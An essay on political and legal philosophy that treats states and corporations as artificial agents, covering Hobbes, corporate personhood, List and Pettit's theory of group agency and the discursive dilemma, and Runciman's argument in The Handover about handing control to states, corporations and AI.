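# States and corporations as artificial agents, and what they show about AI agents that hold power

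## What does it mean to call a state or a corporation an artificial agent?

An artificial agent is an agent that people made, unlike a human being or an animal. States and corporations are the long-established examples, and AI systems that act with some independence are the new one. Lawyers and political philosophers have argued for centuries about what states and corporations are, partly because the facts are odd on any view. For example, a state can owe a debt that none of its citizens owes, and a company can own a factory that none of its shareholders owns. In *The Handover*, the political theorist David Runciman (2023) connects this debate to AI by claiming that people handed over much of the control of their lives to states and corporations long before they built thinking machines.

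### Hobbes's artificial man

The comparison between states and machines is much older than computing. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes opens *Leviathan* (1651) with automata, engines that move themselves by springs and wheels as a watch does. He asks why they should not count as having an artificial life, given that a heart is a kind of spring, the nerves are strings and the joints are wheels. He argues that craftsmen can imitate an animal in this way, and that people can go further and imitate a man by creating a state, an "Artificiall Man" larger and stronger than the natural kind, for their own protection. In his comparison, sovereignty, the supreme power to command, is the soul that moves the whole body. Magistrates are its joints, and reward and punishment are the nerves that make each joint do its duty. Counsellors are its memory, laws are its reason and will, sedition is its sickness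 and civil war is its death.

How literally to take this is unclear. Bhorat thinks that commentators interested in Hobbes's mechanics have overlooked his automata. Bhorat points out that Hobbes also used the word "automaton" for things that happen by chance or spontaneously, and reads the Hobbesian state as an automated device that acts on the human will. That reading fits Hobbes's remark about reward and punishment, which work on people's motives. The comparison with a watch is less helpful for understanding what the state is made of. Hobbes says that man is both the material of the artificial man and its maker. Unlike the springs in a watch, people have to cooperate, so Hobbes needs to explain how a crowd of them can become one thing that acts.

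For Hobbes, a natural person is somebody whose words and actions count as his own, and an artificial person is somebody whose words and actions count as another's. The Latin *persona* meant an actor's mask, and Hobbes keeps the language of the theatre. The one who speaks is the actor, and the one who owns the words is the author. Suppose a woman sends her lawyer to sign a lease. The lawyer signs, but she is the author of the act and owes the rent. If he went beyond the commission she gave him, however, the lease does not bind her, and a landlord who never asked to see the commission took that risk himself. Hobbes calls the right to do an act authority, and authorisation is the act by which people accept another's decisions as their own.

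A bridge or a hospital can have a representative, such as an overseer who sees to its upkeep. Because a bridge cannot authorise anybody, the overseer's authority has to come from the bridge's owners or governors, so there must already be a government to uphold their authority. People can authorise a representative themselves, and in Hobbes's account they create the state by doing so.

Hobbes says a crowd is many persons until every member authorises the same representative, which makes it one person. The unity lies in the representative, since the members still disagree with each other. To authorise the representative, each member makes a covenant with every other: "I Authorise and give up my Right of Governing my selfe", on condition that the other does the same. The representative may be one man or an assembly that decides by majority. Hobbes did not consider whether it could be a machine.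 Whatever this sovereign then does for the common peace and safety counts as the act of every subject, and the sovereign can use everyone's strength.

The terms of Hobbes's covenant are harsh. Those who voted against the sovereign are authors of his acts just as much as those who voted for him. The subjects make the covenant with one another, and the sovereign is not a party to it, so he cannot break it. A rebel whom he punishes is the author of his own punishment. Hobbes also accepts that a sovereign can gain the same authority by conquest, when the defeated submit in exchange for their lives. One can reasonably doubt that a promise made on those terms transfers any right. This doubt is serious because the subjects' authorisation is supposed to make the sovereign's acts their own.

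"Artificial agent" is a modern term, and wider than Hobbes's "artificial person". On the definitions above, the artificial person is the representative, meaning the king or the assembly. Scholars dispute whether the state is an artificial person too. Simendić (2018), in *Persona Civitatis and Thomas Hobbes's Definition of a Commonwealth*, argues, against the readings of Runciman and the historian Quentin Skinner, that *Leviathan* compares the state to an artificial man or an artificial God but never to an artificial person, and that the state includes the flesh-and-blood multitude as well as its group personality. Hobbes does define the commonwealth as "One Person", so the dispute is about what kind of person it is. "Artificial agent" applies to anything people made that acts, whoever or whatever speaks for it.

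### The corporation

The classic description of a corporation comes from *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), in which Chief Justice John Marshall called it "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". He wrote that it has only the properties that its charter gives it or that come with its existence. The British Crown had granted Dartmouth College a charter in 1769 that left its government to a board of trustees. After American independence, New Hampshire passed acts that raised the number of trustees to twenty-one, let the state's executive appoint the additional ones, and created a board of twenty-five overseers, twenty-one of them also state appointees, to control the most important decisions. The trustees challenged these acts in court.

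The properties he thought most important were immortality and individuality. Members die or leave, others replace them, and the body counts as the same individual throughout. Lawyers call this perpetual succession. When a trustee dies, nobody has to transfer the college's land to the next one, because the land belongs to the college. A corporation also makes contracts and goes to court in its own name, so a supplier with an unpaid invoice sues the company rather than its purchasing manager.

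Most business corporations also have limited liability, which Marshall does not mention. Shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares. If a company owes £10 million and its assets sell for £6 million, the creditors lose the other £4 million and cannot claim the shareholders' houses. Courts can make exceptions. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) notes in *From Slaves to Synths* that they can "pierce" the corporate veil where people have used a company to commit fraud or injustice.

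A legal person is anything that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. *Leviathan* uses "person" in a related but different sense, and the legal sense is the one that matters for companies. *Ernst Freund as precursor of the rational study of corporate law* describes legal personhood as a capacity for rights and duties separate from the capacities of all the people involved. It adds that until recently most economists who wrote about firms paid it little attention or dismissed it as a convenient fiction.

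People have long argued about whether a corporation is a fiction. *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About* (2021) observes that earlier scholars found "talismanic meaning" in Marshall's sentences about the artificial being, but those sentences are compatible with more than one view of what a corporation is. In *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality* (1926), the philosopher John Dewey traced the main theories to the political fights that produced them.

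According to the fiction theory, a corporation is only a name. Dewey credits Pope Innocent IV with promulgating the theory in the thirteenth century to explain why the Church could not excommunicate a cathedral chapter, on the grounds that a chapter has neither a body nor a will. The penalty instead fell on every member individually. If the theory is right, a corporation's power belongs to the human beings who act under its name.

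The concession theory holds that a corporation's powers depend on the state's permission, but it can leave open whether the corporation really exists. It developed alongside the centralising national states, which treated guilds, communes and religious congregations as rivals and insisted that such bodies had only the powers the state had granted them. On this theory, the state lends a corporation some of its own power and can set the terms.

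The German jurist Otto Gierke defended the real-entity theory, according to which an organised body is a living group-person with its own will and power. On this view, the law recognises that power but does not create it.

Chesterman instead groups fiction and concession together, as theories on which the state creates the corporation, and adds an "aggregate" theory, on which the corporation is shorthand for a web of private agreements. Dewey's division seems better for questions about power, because a body might be real and still owe all its legal powers to a grant. None of these theories fits a large modern company well. Incorporation is now a matter of filling in forms, so it is hard to see as a special favour from the state. Thousands of changing shareholders own the company without running it, so it is not obvious which people its name stands for. And the idea of a group will is mysterious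 without an account of how such a will forms.

Dewey's more damaging complaint was that the theories do not settle anything, because people on opposite sides had used each of them. Some called trade unions real persons to make them liable for damages, and others did so to defend their dignity against outside control. Dewey wrote that American business corporations "had it both ways". They had clear title to property as entities, but could plead that they were fictitious when somebody pressed a moral obligation on them.

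The Dartmouth case supports his view. Marshall called a corporation a "mere creature of law", but he decided that New Hampshire could not rewrite the college's charter, even though government had helped to create the corporation. The charter was a contract, the Constitution forbade the states to impair contracts, and New Hampshire had inherited the Crown's obligations along with its powers.

Dewey argued that "person" in law means whatever the law makes it mean, so he proposed asking what difference the status makes instead of looking for an essence. Legal rights and duties change how people and corporations behave, but they don't change how molecules or trees behave.

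### Agents, legal persons and minds

That is good advice for a court, but it does not establish whether a corporation makes decisions. For that question, philosophers use the idea of an intentional agent, which is anything that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on both. A cat that hears a tin being opened, finds the kitchen door shut and goes round by the window is an intentional agent. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit, 2023) gives a simpler example, a robot that sets fallen cups and bottles upright on a table. The robot has to detect which objects are lying down and adjust its movements to their size, shape and distance. A sunflower that follows the sun also gets a result reliably, but it does not qualify because it copes with too narrow a range of circumstances.

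The same test separates groups from crowds. Pettit imagines strangers on a beach who form a human chain to rescue a drowning child. They act together, but there is no fact about what the group would have done if the child had been on a crumbling cliff, because nothing in its organisation covers that case. A firm, a church or a state has procedures for deciding what to do when circumstances change. It is a group agent, an organised group that is an intentional agent in its own right. In *Group agency and social ontology*, Christian List describes the theory he developed with Pettit as one that takes the attitudes of groups seriously while giving group agency "individualistic" foundations.

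Members of a group agent must knowingly play their parts, but Pettit does not require that they do so freely. Someone who takes a job because the alternative is starvation still helps make up the company. So a group can be an effective agent even if it has very little claim on anyone's loyalty.

Runciman's notion of an artificial agent looks looser than Pettit's. Runciman defines states, corporations and AIs by their ability to act in the world, and he separates acting from thinking. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating without knowing what it is doing or why. The thermostat probably fails Pettit's test for the same reason the sunflower does. Some apparent disagreements about whether an institution or a machine is "really" an agent may arise because one person is using Runciman's standard and the other Pettit's.

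A power holder is an agent whose decisions determine what others may do, get or suffer, such as a bank that turns down a mortgage application. Legitimacy is the right to hold power. A police officer and a man in a hired police uniform may both get drivers to pull over, but only the officer has the right to. Hobbes similarly defines authority as a right, but he counts surrender to a conqueror as authorisation, which separates right from force less sharply than most people would now want.

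An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions under limited supervision. For example, someone might ask it to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon that lands before noon on Friday. The system decides to search several sites, skip one that will not load, compare the fares and buy the ticket. A chatbot that only answers a question about flights is not an AI agent in this sense.

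Agency, legal standing and consciousness are separate properties, so an agent need not have legal standing or be conscious, in the sense of having experiences such as pain. Chesterman lists temples in India and a river in New Zealand among the things that have legal personality, though a river pursues no goals. The river is also a difficult case for Dewey's test, because its legal personality changes how the people around it have to behave but not how it flows. Roman slaves were conscious, made plans and acted on them, but Roman law treated them as property. The bottle-righting robot is an agent with no legal standing and, presumably, no experiences.

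A company is a legal person and, if Pettit is right, an agent. This doesn't settle whether it feels anything, because his test of agency requires only goals, representations and action. Pettit also calls group agents persons because, through whoever speaks for them, they can make commitments, invite others to rely on them, and answer for failures. He distinguishes this functional sense of personhood from personhood as a moral status.

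People easily confuse legal status, moral status and power. In 2017 Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot that Chesterman describes as in essence a chatbot with a silicone face. He distinguishes instrumental reasons for making something a legal person, such as simpler contracts or a clear target for lawsuits, from the reason that it has moral worth. The usual argument for corporate personality is instrumental, so a company's registration is not evidence that it has an inner life. Power does not depend on legal or moral status either. An AI agent that decided which applicants got a mortgage would hold power even if it had no experiences and no standing in any court.

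Philosophers are discussing how these agents are related. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), the announcement of an Oxford conference, mentions the idea that group agency is itself a sort of artificial agency. People made states and corporations and gave them power by covenant, by charter or simply by acquiescing, and they may do the same with AI agents. The obvious objection to the comparison is that states and corporations consist of human beings, while AI agents do not. Runciman considers this objection to his own argument and thinks the comparison survives. Chesterman, who is concerned with legal personality, thinks the analogy fails here, because a corporation's decisions ultimately trace back to people, while an AI system's actions may be opaque even to the people who built it. Human beings were both the maker and the material of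 Hobbes's artificial man. They also make AI agents, but they don't make an AI agent's decisions, and the question is whether AI agents with power would repeat the history of states and corporations.

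## How can a group reach a decision that none of its members holds?

Anyone who thinks an organised body has a will of its own has to explain how that will forms from the wills of many people. In *Group agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit explain this without appealing to a collective spirit. They argue that companies, churches and states really are agents, over and above the people who compose them. Much of their case rests on a problem about voting. When members vote on several connected questions, the results can contradict each other even though every member is consistent. To avoid this, a group may have to make decisions that differ from what its members think.

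### Three judges and a contract

Legal scholars noticed the problem in courts. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described it in 1986, although List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, mentions a similar example from 1921. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, use Kornhauser and Sager's case of a court with three judges, who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes him liable if there was a valid contract and he did what it forbade, and not otherwise. The judges hold these views:

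| | Was there a valid contract? | Was his conduct a breach? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge applies the law correctly. Judge 2 thinks the defendant did what such a contract would forbid, but that the contract was not valid, so the defendant owes nothing. But in the bottom row, a majority finds that there was a contract, a majority finds a breach, and a majority denies liability, which the law does not allow. This happens because a different pair of judges supports each premise, and only Judge 3 supports both.

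The defendant wins by two votes to one if the judges vote only on liability, but he loses if they vote on the contract and the breach and then apply the law to the results. Kornhauser called this the doctrinal paradox, because two sensible procedures produce opposite verdicts from the same opinions. Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma, because it can arise wherever people reason together about connected questions, with or without a legal doctrine. He and List point out that the court could also keep the majority's view on liability and overrule the majority on one of the premises. A court that denied the breach to reach the verdict it wanted would look dishonest, but its findings would be consistent.

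### Three workers and a pay rise

Whichever way the court rules, at least one judge agrees with the verdict. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) describes a case in which no member agrees with the group's decision. The workers who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so if and only if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable.

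| | Is the danger serious? | Is the guard effective? | Is the loss bearable? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three workers want to keep the pay rise, each for a different reason. But suppose the chair has them vote on each premise separately and adopts whatever conclusion follows from the results. Each premise passes by two votes to one, so the company gives up the pay rise.

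Voting directly on the pay rise would have respected what all the workers want, but it would have left the company unable to explain its decision. If an inspector asked why it had not bought the guard, the only truthful answer would be that all the workers had voted against it. The company could not say that the danger was slight, that the guard would not work or that the workers could not afford it, because a majority of them rejects each of those claims.

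A group can run into the dilemma even if it never votes on premises, because its past decisions restrict its later ones. Pettit imagines a political party whose members vote in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September they vote on whether to spend more on everything else. One member opposes higher taxes and wants more for defence, so she would cut other spending. Another also opposes higher taxes but would cut defence and spend more elsewhere. The third would raise taxes and spend more on both. Every member has a workable budget, but the party has committed itself by majority vote to spending more on everything without raising taxes. (The example leaves borrowing aside.)

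Pettit argues that any group that pursues a purpose through discussion will sooner or later find that its past judgments require one answer to a new question while the majority favours another. The group can't pursue its purpose effectively if it acts on contradictory judgments, and nobody will rely on it if it drops old commitments whenever they become inconvenient. So it has to make its judgments consistent as a group and can't leave consistency to each member. Pettit calls this collectivising reason. He expects a party that refused to do it to become a laughing-stock. Real parties promise incompatible things fairly often and survive, and Pettit allows that a group may sometimes live with an inconsistency, openly or covertly. But he claims that a group that generally did so could not be an effective or credible agent.

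### The impossibility theorem

One might blame majority voting for all this and look for a better method of combining opinions. List and Pettit proved that no method can satisfy four conditions at once. In List's later formulation, they are:

- Universal domain: the method must work for every possible combination of members' opinions, as long as each member's own opinions are consistent and complete. Opinions are complete if, for every proposition under discussion, the member accepts either it or its negation.
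- Collective rationality: the group's opinions must also be consistent and complete.
- Anonymity: all members count equally, so if two of them swapped opinions the result would be the same.
- Systematicity: the group's opinion on a proposition must depend only on what the members think about that proposition, and it must depend on this in the same way for every proposition. If two votes out of three are enough to accept "there was a contract", they are enough to accept "he is not liable".

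The theorem applies when a group has to judge at least two separate propositions and a compound of them, such as "P and Q", "P or Q" or "if P then Q". A group that faces a single yes-or-no question can safely use majority voting.

The contract case is enough to prove the theorem for a group of three. Two judges accept that there was a contract, two accept that there was a breach, and two accept that the defendant is not liable. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, so the court must accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts the law. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept that there was no contract and no breach but that the defendant is liable, which also contradicts the law. This holds whether the court's rule requires one vote, two votes or all three. Similar cases exist for larger groups.

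A group therefore has to give up at least one of the conditions. The premise-based procedure, in which members vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion, gives up systematicity. The court decides by majority whether there was a contract and a breach, then deduces liability from those two findings and ignores the judges' votes on liability itself. The procedure keeps the other conditions in this case, because it works whatever opinions the judges hold, treats the judges equally and always gives consistent and complete findings.

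The drawback of voting on premises is that somebody has to choose them. List and Pettit say that the premises must be logically independent of each other, since otherwise the votes on them could conflict, but several sets of propositions may pass that test. They acknowledge that members can disagree about which set to use, because one person's premise may be another's conclusion. The choice can decide the outcome, so whoever makes it has a good deal of power over the group, even if every vote then counts equally.

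A group can also avoid the problem by giving up universal domain, if its members' opinions are similar enough. Suppose an odd number of members can be lined up from left to right so that, on every question, all the supporters stand on one side and all the opponents on the other. Majority voting then always gives the opinions of the member in the middle, which are consistent. Discussion might bring a group closer to this pattern, but it isn't guaranteed to.

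A group can also give up completeness by leaving some questions open. List and Pettit show that a group voting on *k* propositions avoids contradiction if it accepts only those that more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support. For the court's three questions, the threshold is more than two thirds, so all three judges must agree. In the contract case the judges are not unanimous on any question, so the court would have no findings.

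The remaining condition is anonymity. A group that gives it up can adopt one person's opinions, which will be as consistent as that person is. List reports a theorem by Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees showing that if a group gives up anonymity but keeps the other three conditions, the only methods left are dictatorships, in which the group's opinions always match those of one fixed member. According to List and Pettit, the directors of many companies have the more limited authority to stop the company from contradicting itself, and shareholders can revolt if the directors misuse it.

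The theorem reveals a difference between Hobbes's two kinds of sovereign, the monarch and the assembly, that he did not discuss. A monarch with consistent opinions can give consistent commands, but an assembly of equally consistent people may vote for contradictory laws. The dictatorship case also helps to show that, in List and Pettit's theory, a group can be an agent without ever holding an opinion that all its members reject. A company that always follows its founder's opinions can be such an agent, because a group is an agent if it forms attitudes that fit together and acts on them. The discursive dilemma explains why a group that listens to all its members can't do this simply by copying their majority on each issue.

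### How the group depends on its members

List and Pettit use "supervenience", a term from the philosophy of mind, to describe the link between a group's attitudes and its members' attitudes. A group's attitudes supervene on its members' attitudes if the group's cannot differ unless some member's do. The workers' company shows how this can be true even though no member holds the view that the company adopts.

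Suppose a second company uses the same premise-based procedure. Its three workers also unanimously oppose giving up the pay rise, but all because they think the danger is slight. This company keeps the pay rise, while the first one gives it up. The votes on the pay rise itself are the same in both companies, so the decisions must differ because of what the workers think about the danger, the guard and the loss. To know what a group like this will decide on one issue, one has to know what its members think about the related issues.

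However, the members' opinions settle the decision only if the procedure stays the same. The first company would have kept the pay rise if its workers had voted directly on the conclusion. In their book, List and Pettit say that a group's attitudes and actions supervene on its members' "contributions". If we count keeping up the procedure as one of these contributions, the group depends wholly on what its members think and do.

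Supervenience rules out a group mind that exists independently of the group's members, but it doesn't show that a group mind exists. The length of a traffic jam also supervenes on what the drivers do, and nobody considers the jam an agent. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, objects that List and Pettit, by calling the relation supervenience, assume that something exists at the group level. In Spiegel's view, one could equally conclude from the contradictory votes that the people had failed to form a group, or adjust the voting rule until they could agree on a result. This is a good objection to treating supervenience as proof of a group mind. It has less force against a company that has adopted a workable procedure and acts on the results, but even then the realist needs a separate argument that the company is an agent.

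### List's argument from explanation

List gives such an argument in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. His wider purpose is to compare groups with AI systems, but this argument concerns only groups. It has two premises.

The first premise is that we can make sense of how certain organised collectives behave only by treating them as agents. List draws his evidence from the social sciences. Economists model a firm as a rational agent that maximises profit, and he suggests that a firm may fit the model of a self-interested rational agent better than any human does. Scholars of international relations often model the Cold War as a game between two strategic players, the United States and the Soviet Union.

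The second premise is that if people have to ascribe a property to something to explain its behaviour, they are provisionally justified in believing that it really has that property. People believe in gravity and electromagnetic fields, for example, because physicists cannot explain certain phenomena without them. List concludes that people are provisionally justified in believing that these collectives really are agents. The justification is provisional because scientists may revise their theories, or somebody may find a special reason to distrust them.

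The first premise is easier to attack. Not all theorists of the firm treat it as a single agent, and on the aggregate theory, "the corporation" is shorthand for a web of agreements between individuals. The model of the Cold War as a two-player game is also a deliberate simplification. The argument requires such models to be indispensable, and this one might only be useful.

The same premise determines which collectives qualify as agents. The pedestrians on a street do not, because treating them as one agent tells us nothing more about what they will do. Nor, presumably, do people who share a postcode or whose telephone numbers are even, which are among Pettit's examples of arbitrary groups. List also excludes workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide something they all need. They coordinate and may share an intention, but the agents are still the individual workers and villagers.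 The strangers who form a human chain on the beach fail for a similar reason. A trade union that organises a strike has a better claim than the strikers, since it can adopt a policy, keep a record of it and revise it the next year.

A group can be an agent even when its members disagree. List counts a government as one even if its members fight over its aims for years, as long as observers need to treat it as an agent to explain what it does overall. It is less clear how much disorder a group can have and still be a single agent. A state in which two rival cabinets issue contradictory orders to the same army has presumably stopped being one agent, at least temporarily.

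### The view that only individuals act

Philosophers who reject group agents have usually said that talk about them is figurative. Anthony Quinton held that when people ascribe a belief or an intention to a group, they are indirectly ascribing it to all or most of its members. On his view, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws means that most industrial workers are. This seems right for the working class, which has no procedure for deciding anything, but it fails for the workers' company, which decided to give up the pay rise although no member was in favour.

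Quinton could reply that the members at least accept the procedure and therefore its results. Spiegel similarly suggests that members may assent to a group's output explicitly or implicitly. They probably do, or the company would fall apart. But they assent after the decision is made, and their assent doesn't mean that any of them had reached the same conclusion from the evidence. Other philosophers, such as Michael Bratman, require more for a shared intention than Quinton does. Bratman says that each member must intend that they act together, partly because the others intend it too, and that all of them must know this. Pettit replies that people who meet these requirements could still let every majority vote stand, and then their group would contradict itself like the party with the impossible budget.

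Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes two other versions of individualism. Shortly after the Second World War, Lewis argued that respecting the dignity of individuals requires acknowledging that only individuals act and answer for their actions. Velasquez argued that a corporation's actions always originate in its members, although the corporation may shape their intentions. He later distinguished intrinsic intentionality, which belongs to a being whose conscious mind literally contains beliefs and purposes, from "as-if" intentionality. He held that a corporation has only "as-if" intentionality, either because people describe it by analogy with a person or because an authority, such as a legislator, declares that everyone is to treat it as if it had intentions.

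Realists can accept a lot of this. Every company contract carries a person's signature, and Pettit agrees that a group cannot exist without its members. He also denies that his theory involves any collective consciousness. But he asks why something that behaves like an agent in every relevant respect would not be one. One possible answer is that agency requires inherently mental material, but Pettit replies that brain tissue doesn't look inherently mental either. Another is that someone else controls the group, but a group with a working procedure forms its judgments internally. A third is that a group's judgments may have no definite meaning, but Pettit replies that members state them in ordinary words, which have definite meanings.

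This reply does not refute Velasquez, who also requires an agent to be conscious. If having a belief requires a conscious mind, a company has no beliefs, and neither does Pettit's bottle-righting robot. Pettit's test of agency does not require consciousness, so to that extent the two sides use the word "agent" differently. Lewis worries largely about who should answer for what a group does, which is a separate question from whether the group acts.

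*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) raises a more awkward objection to List and Pettit. They take the voting results to show that a group must often believe what few of its members believe, and that its belief on one proposition often depends on their attitudes to others. They infer that facts about groups do not readily reduce to facts about individuals and cannot be predicted from them. The article calls this inference invalid, and the pay-rise case seems to bear this out. Anyone who knows the procedure and how the three workers judge the three premises can easily work out the company's decision, even though it differs from what every worker wants.

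The realist's best answer is that large organisations are different. Nobody could list what thousands of civil servants think about every question that bears on a tax policy, but a taxpayer can predict fairly well that the ministry will enforce the policy it has published. List and Pettit compare this to how people understand each other through beliefs and desires, without knowing what individual neurons are doing. They call their arguments for group autonomy epistemological, meaning that the arguments are about what an observer can work out.

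Spiegel thinks this concedes that group agents are only a convenience. She compares them to thermodynamics, which describes a gas more simply than an account of every particle would, but can be derived from the statistical mechanics of those particles. She expects that researchers, with help from AI, may describe more and more collective behaviour in terms of individuals. But her comparison doesn't clearly support her view, because physicists who explain temperature by the motion of molecules don't conclude that gases have no temperature. A company could likewise be a real agent even if one could, in principle, explain everything it did in terms of its staff. Such an explanation would, however, threaten the claim in List's first premise that treating the company as an agent is indispensable.

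That claim is partly empirical, and *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* describes a way to test it on the United States Supreme Court. In some of the Court's cases that involve a discursive dilemma, the opinion states a premise that only a minority of the justices accept. If later courts gave such premises as much weight as reasoning that most justices supported, this would be evidence that the Court has a mind of its own. If they gave the majority's reasoning more weight, this would suggest that the minds of the individual justices can explain the Court's influence. However, the Court is an unusually favourable case for individualists, because it has only nine members, who publish their votes and often their reasons. Even if a group mind were unnecessary to explain the Court, it might still be necessary to explain a ministry or an oil company.

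## What does Runciman mean by saying that we have already handed over control?

Many people fear that they will come to depend on powerful machines that they built and cannot be sure of controlling. In *The Handover*, Runciman thinks that this happened long ago, and that the machines were states and corporations. Control is his main interest, and his argument does not depend on whether a ministry or an oil company has a mind. He thinks it is hard to explain what modern states and corporations do without crediting them with something beyond their members, but he leaves open whether this is a mind, a will or just "a big, clunking fist". He is wary of the idea of group minds partly because people have used it to silence dissenters, by telling them that their group thinks otherwise.

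He had worked on the subject for some years before the book came out. Runciman (2017), in *States, corporations, thinking machines*, took it to a symposium at an AI conference. The book's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. States and corporations are artificial agents, and their advantage over people lies in acting, not in thinking.
2. The modern forms differ from ancient Rome or the Catholic Church because people can copy them from place to place, and because they work whoever staffs them.
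3. Their spread changed human life so much that it deserves to be called the First Singularity.
4. They are the forerunners of AI and also its makers, since their power and money made it possible to build thinking machines.
5. AI therefore arrives in a world that artificial agents already dominate, and what matters most is how states, corporations and AIs deal with each other.
6. States and corporations have never wholly escaped their human make-up, but thinking machines may change that.

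### Stronger but not cleverer

Runciman introduces the difference between acting and thinking with an exercise from management courses. A team has to cross an imaginary river full of sharks, using pieces of paper as islands. Nobody can get across alone, so the members have to pool their strength and agree on a plan. In Runciman's terms, they need a collective body and a collective mind. Outside such exercises, groups often have one without the other. The slaves who built the pyramids were a collective body with no say in the plan. Mathematicians who work on a problem together form a collective mind without pooling any physical strength.

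Hobbes compares the state to an automaton, but unlike a robot, a state can't be seen or touched. Runciman tries out the idea that the state is an algorithm, a set of steps for producing a result. A recipe is an algorithm in this sense. It isn't food itself, but people who follow it get food, just as people who follow the state's procedures are supposed to get safer and healthier lives.

Runciman also considers a more ambitious reading by the historian of science George Dyson, who took *Leviathan* to describe a kind of distributed artificial intelligence that combines the thoughts of citizens. Runciman rejects this because Hobbes never says the state has an intelligence of its own. Hobbes thought groups of people tended to be stupider than their members. He knew a monarch could be an idiot, but he preferred monarchy because he thought endless violent disagreement about who should rule was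 worse. He meant the state to work whether the people in office were clever or foolish.

Hobbes's state is an artificial agent, and Runciman calls its special power "superagency". Its decisions are recognisably human, but they reach much further than anything a person could do. *Paschal Donohoe reviews David Runciman's The Handover*, which Donohoe wrote while he was an Irish government minister, gives the example of social insurance, which can affect people's health for a century after a government sets it up.

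Runciman may be too quick to deny that the state thinks. Hobbes gives his artificial man a memory, a reason and a will, though one could reply that counsellors and lawmakers do the actual thinking. List and Pettit's workers' company is harder to explain this way, because it reached a conclusion from its own premises that none of its workers had reached. That looks like thinking, even if it was done poorly. Runciman's claim that states are no cleverer than people is more convincing.

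Even friendly readers tend to lose this distinction. Smith's *Cyborgs Old & New*, an admiring review in the *Literary Review*, describes Runciman's states and corporations as "artificial intelligences". Runciman and Azhar (2020) discussed the same argument on Azeem Azhar's podcast under the title *Superintelligence Already Rules the World*, which the later book contradicts. Runciman can be loose about the distinction himself. While discussing Hobbes in a public interview with Helen Lewis in November 2023 (*Lewis-Runciman transcript*), he said that the state is "just a bloody robot".

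Whether states are superintelligent or only very strong affects how much the comparison with AI should reassure or alarm us. People have lived with states for centuries, but if states are no cleverer than their subjects, that experience is evidence only about living with something strong, and not about living with a superintelligence.

### Why Rome was not a robot

Runciman argues that modern states and corporations are new because they can be replicated. Great power and long life don't set them apart, since Rome had power over most of the world that its people knew and the Catholic Church has lasted for two thousand years. He thinks pre-modern institutions were very hard to move from one place to another, whereas there now seems to be a blueprint that works in very different conditions. Denmark and South Korea, for example, are both prosperous, although they have little else in common. He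 concludes that modern states and corporations resemble smart machines more than they resemble their own ancestors.

In *David Runciman's armchair politics*, a hostile review in the *New Statesman*, Eagleton (2023) objects that feudalism also spread over much of the globe. He adds that nobody can understand the British and Bolivian states as copies of one design, because different wars, revolutions and colonial histories formed them.

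The Church may be a better counterexample to Runciman than feudalism, in which a vassal swore loyalty to a particular lord and much depended on who the two were. When a bishop dies, another takes over the diocese, and in the twelfth century Cistercian monks founded hundreds of abbeys across Europe under a common set of rules. People were copying institutions, and making them independent of whoever held office, long before the seventeenth century. Modern states and corporations have spread further and serve more purposes, but this looks like a difference of degree.

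Denmark and South Korea are also both successes, and a fair test of the blueprint has to include failures. The United States and its allies helped build a state in Afghanistan after 2001, with a constitution, ministries and an army, and it collapsed in 2021. Runciman allows for such cases when he says copying a state is harder than it looks. But if copying often fails, the people and the place matter more than his comparison with machines suggests. Replicability describes software better than states, because a developer can run thousands of identical copies of an AI system, and Runciman agrees that no two states are identical.

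### The First Singularity

The word "singularity" comes from speculation about AI. *AI as Social Technology* traces its role in current debates to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 urged people to prepare for AI to pass quickly from human-level intelligence to something far beyond it, with goals of its own. The essay calls it a scandal that this dream still shapes those debates.

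Runciman uses the term "First Singularity" for a change that has already happened. Over the past two centuries, economies that had barely grown for millennia grew explosively. Life expectancy more than doubled, huge cities appeared in unpromising places, and education and leisure spread beyond a small elite. He calls this a singularity because it changed what it was like to be human, which is what people now expect AI to do. It was much tamer than the singularity Vinge described, since it took generations and involved no superintelligence.

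Runciman admits that people also credit the change to the scientific revolution, the Industrial Revolution, capitalism, globalisation or luck. His claim that states and corporations "facilitated" it is easy to accept. A city that wants sewers needs engineers who know how to build them, but it also needs a government that can raise the money and keep the pipes in repair after those engineers have died. This shows that people came to rely on states and corporations. However, Runciman also says that these machines "remade us", which is a much bigger claim. To support it, he would need to separate their effect from that of science and industry.

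He does not think the result was all good. He mentions world wars, colonial exploitation and damage to the environment, and says that if the world ends through war or the exhaustion of its resources, states and corporations will have done it. In the interview with Lewis, he said that four dangers often discussed by people who study human extinction are all in the hands of states and corporations: AI, climate change, engineered or accidental pandemics, and nuclear war.

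### Did anyone hand over control?

The book's subtitle says that "we gave" control of our lives to corporations, states and AIs, and Runciman writes that the human parts of Hobbes's state join in willingly. Eagleton replies, "Not a handover, but a smash-and-grab". He asks whether "we" includes the millions of Indians who died as a result of British colonialism, the West Africans whom the French state subjugated, or the Native Americans whom European settlers massacred. In his view, the liberal state worked for a particular class and never stood above society. That class used the state to open up markets and get cheap labour by force.

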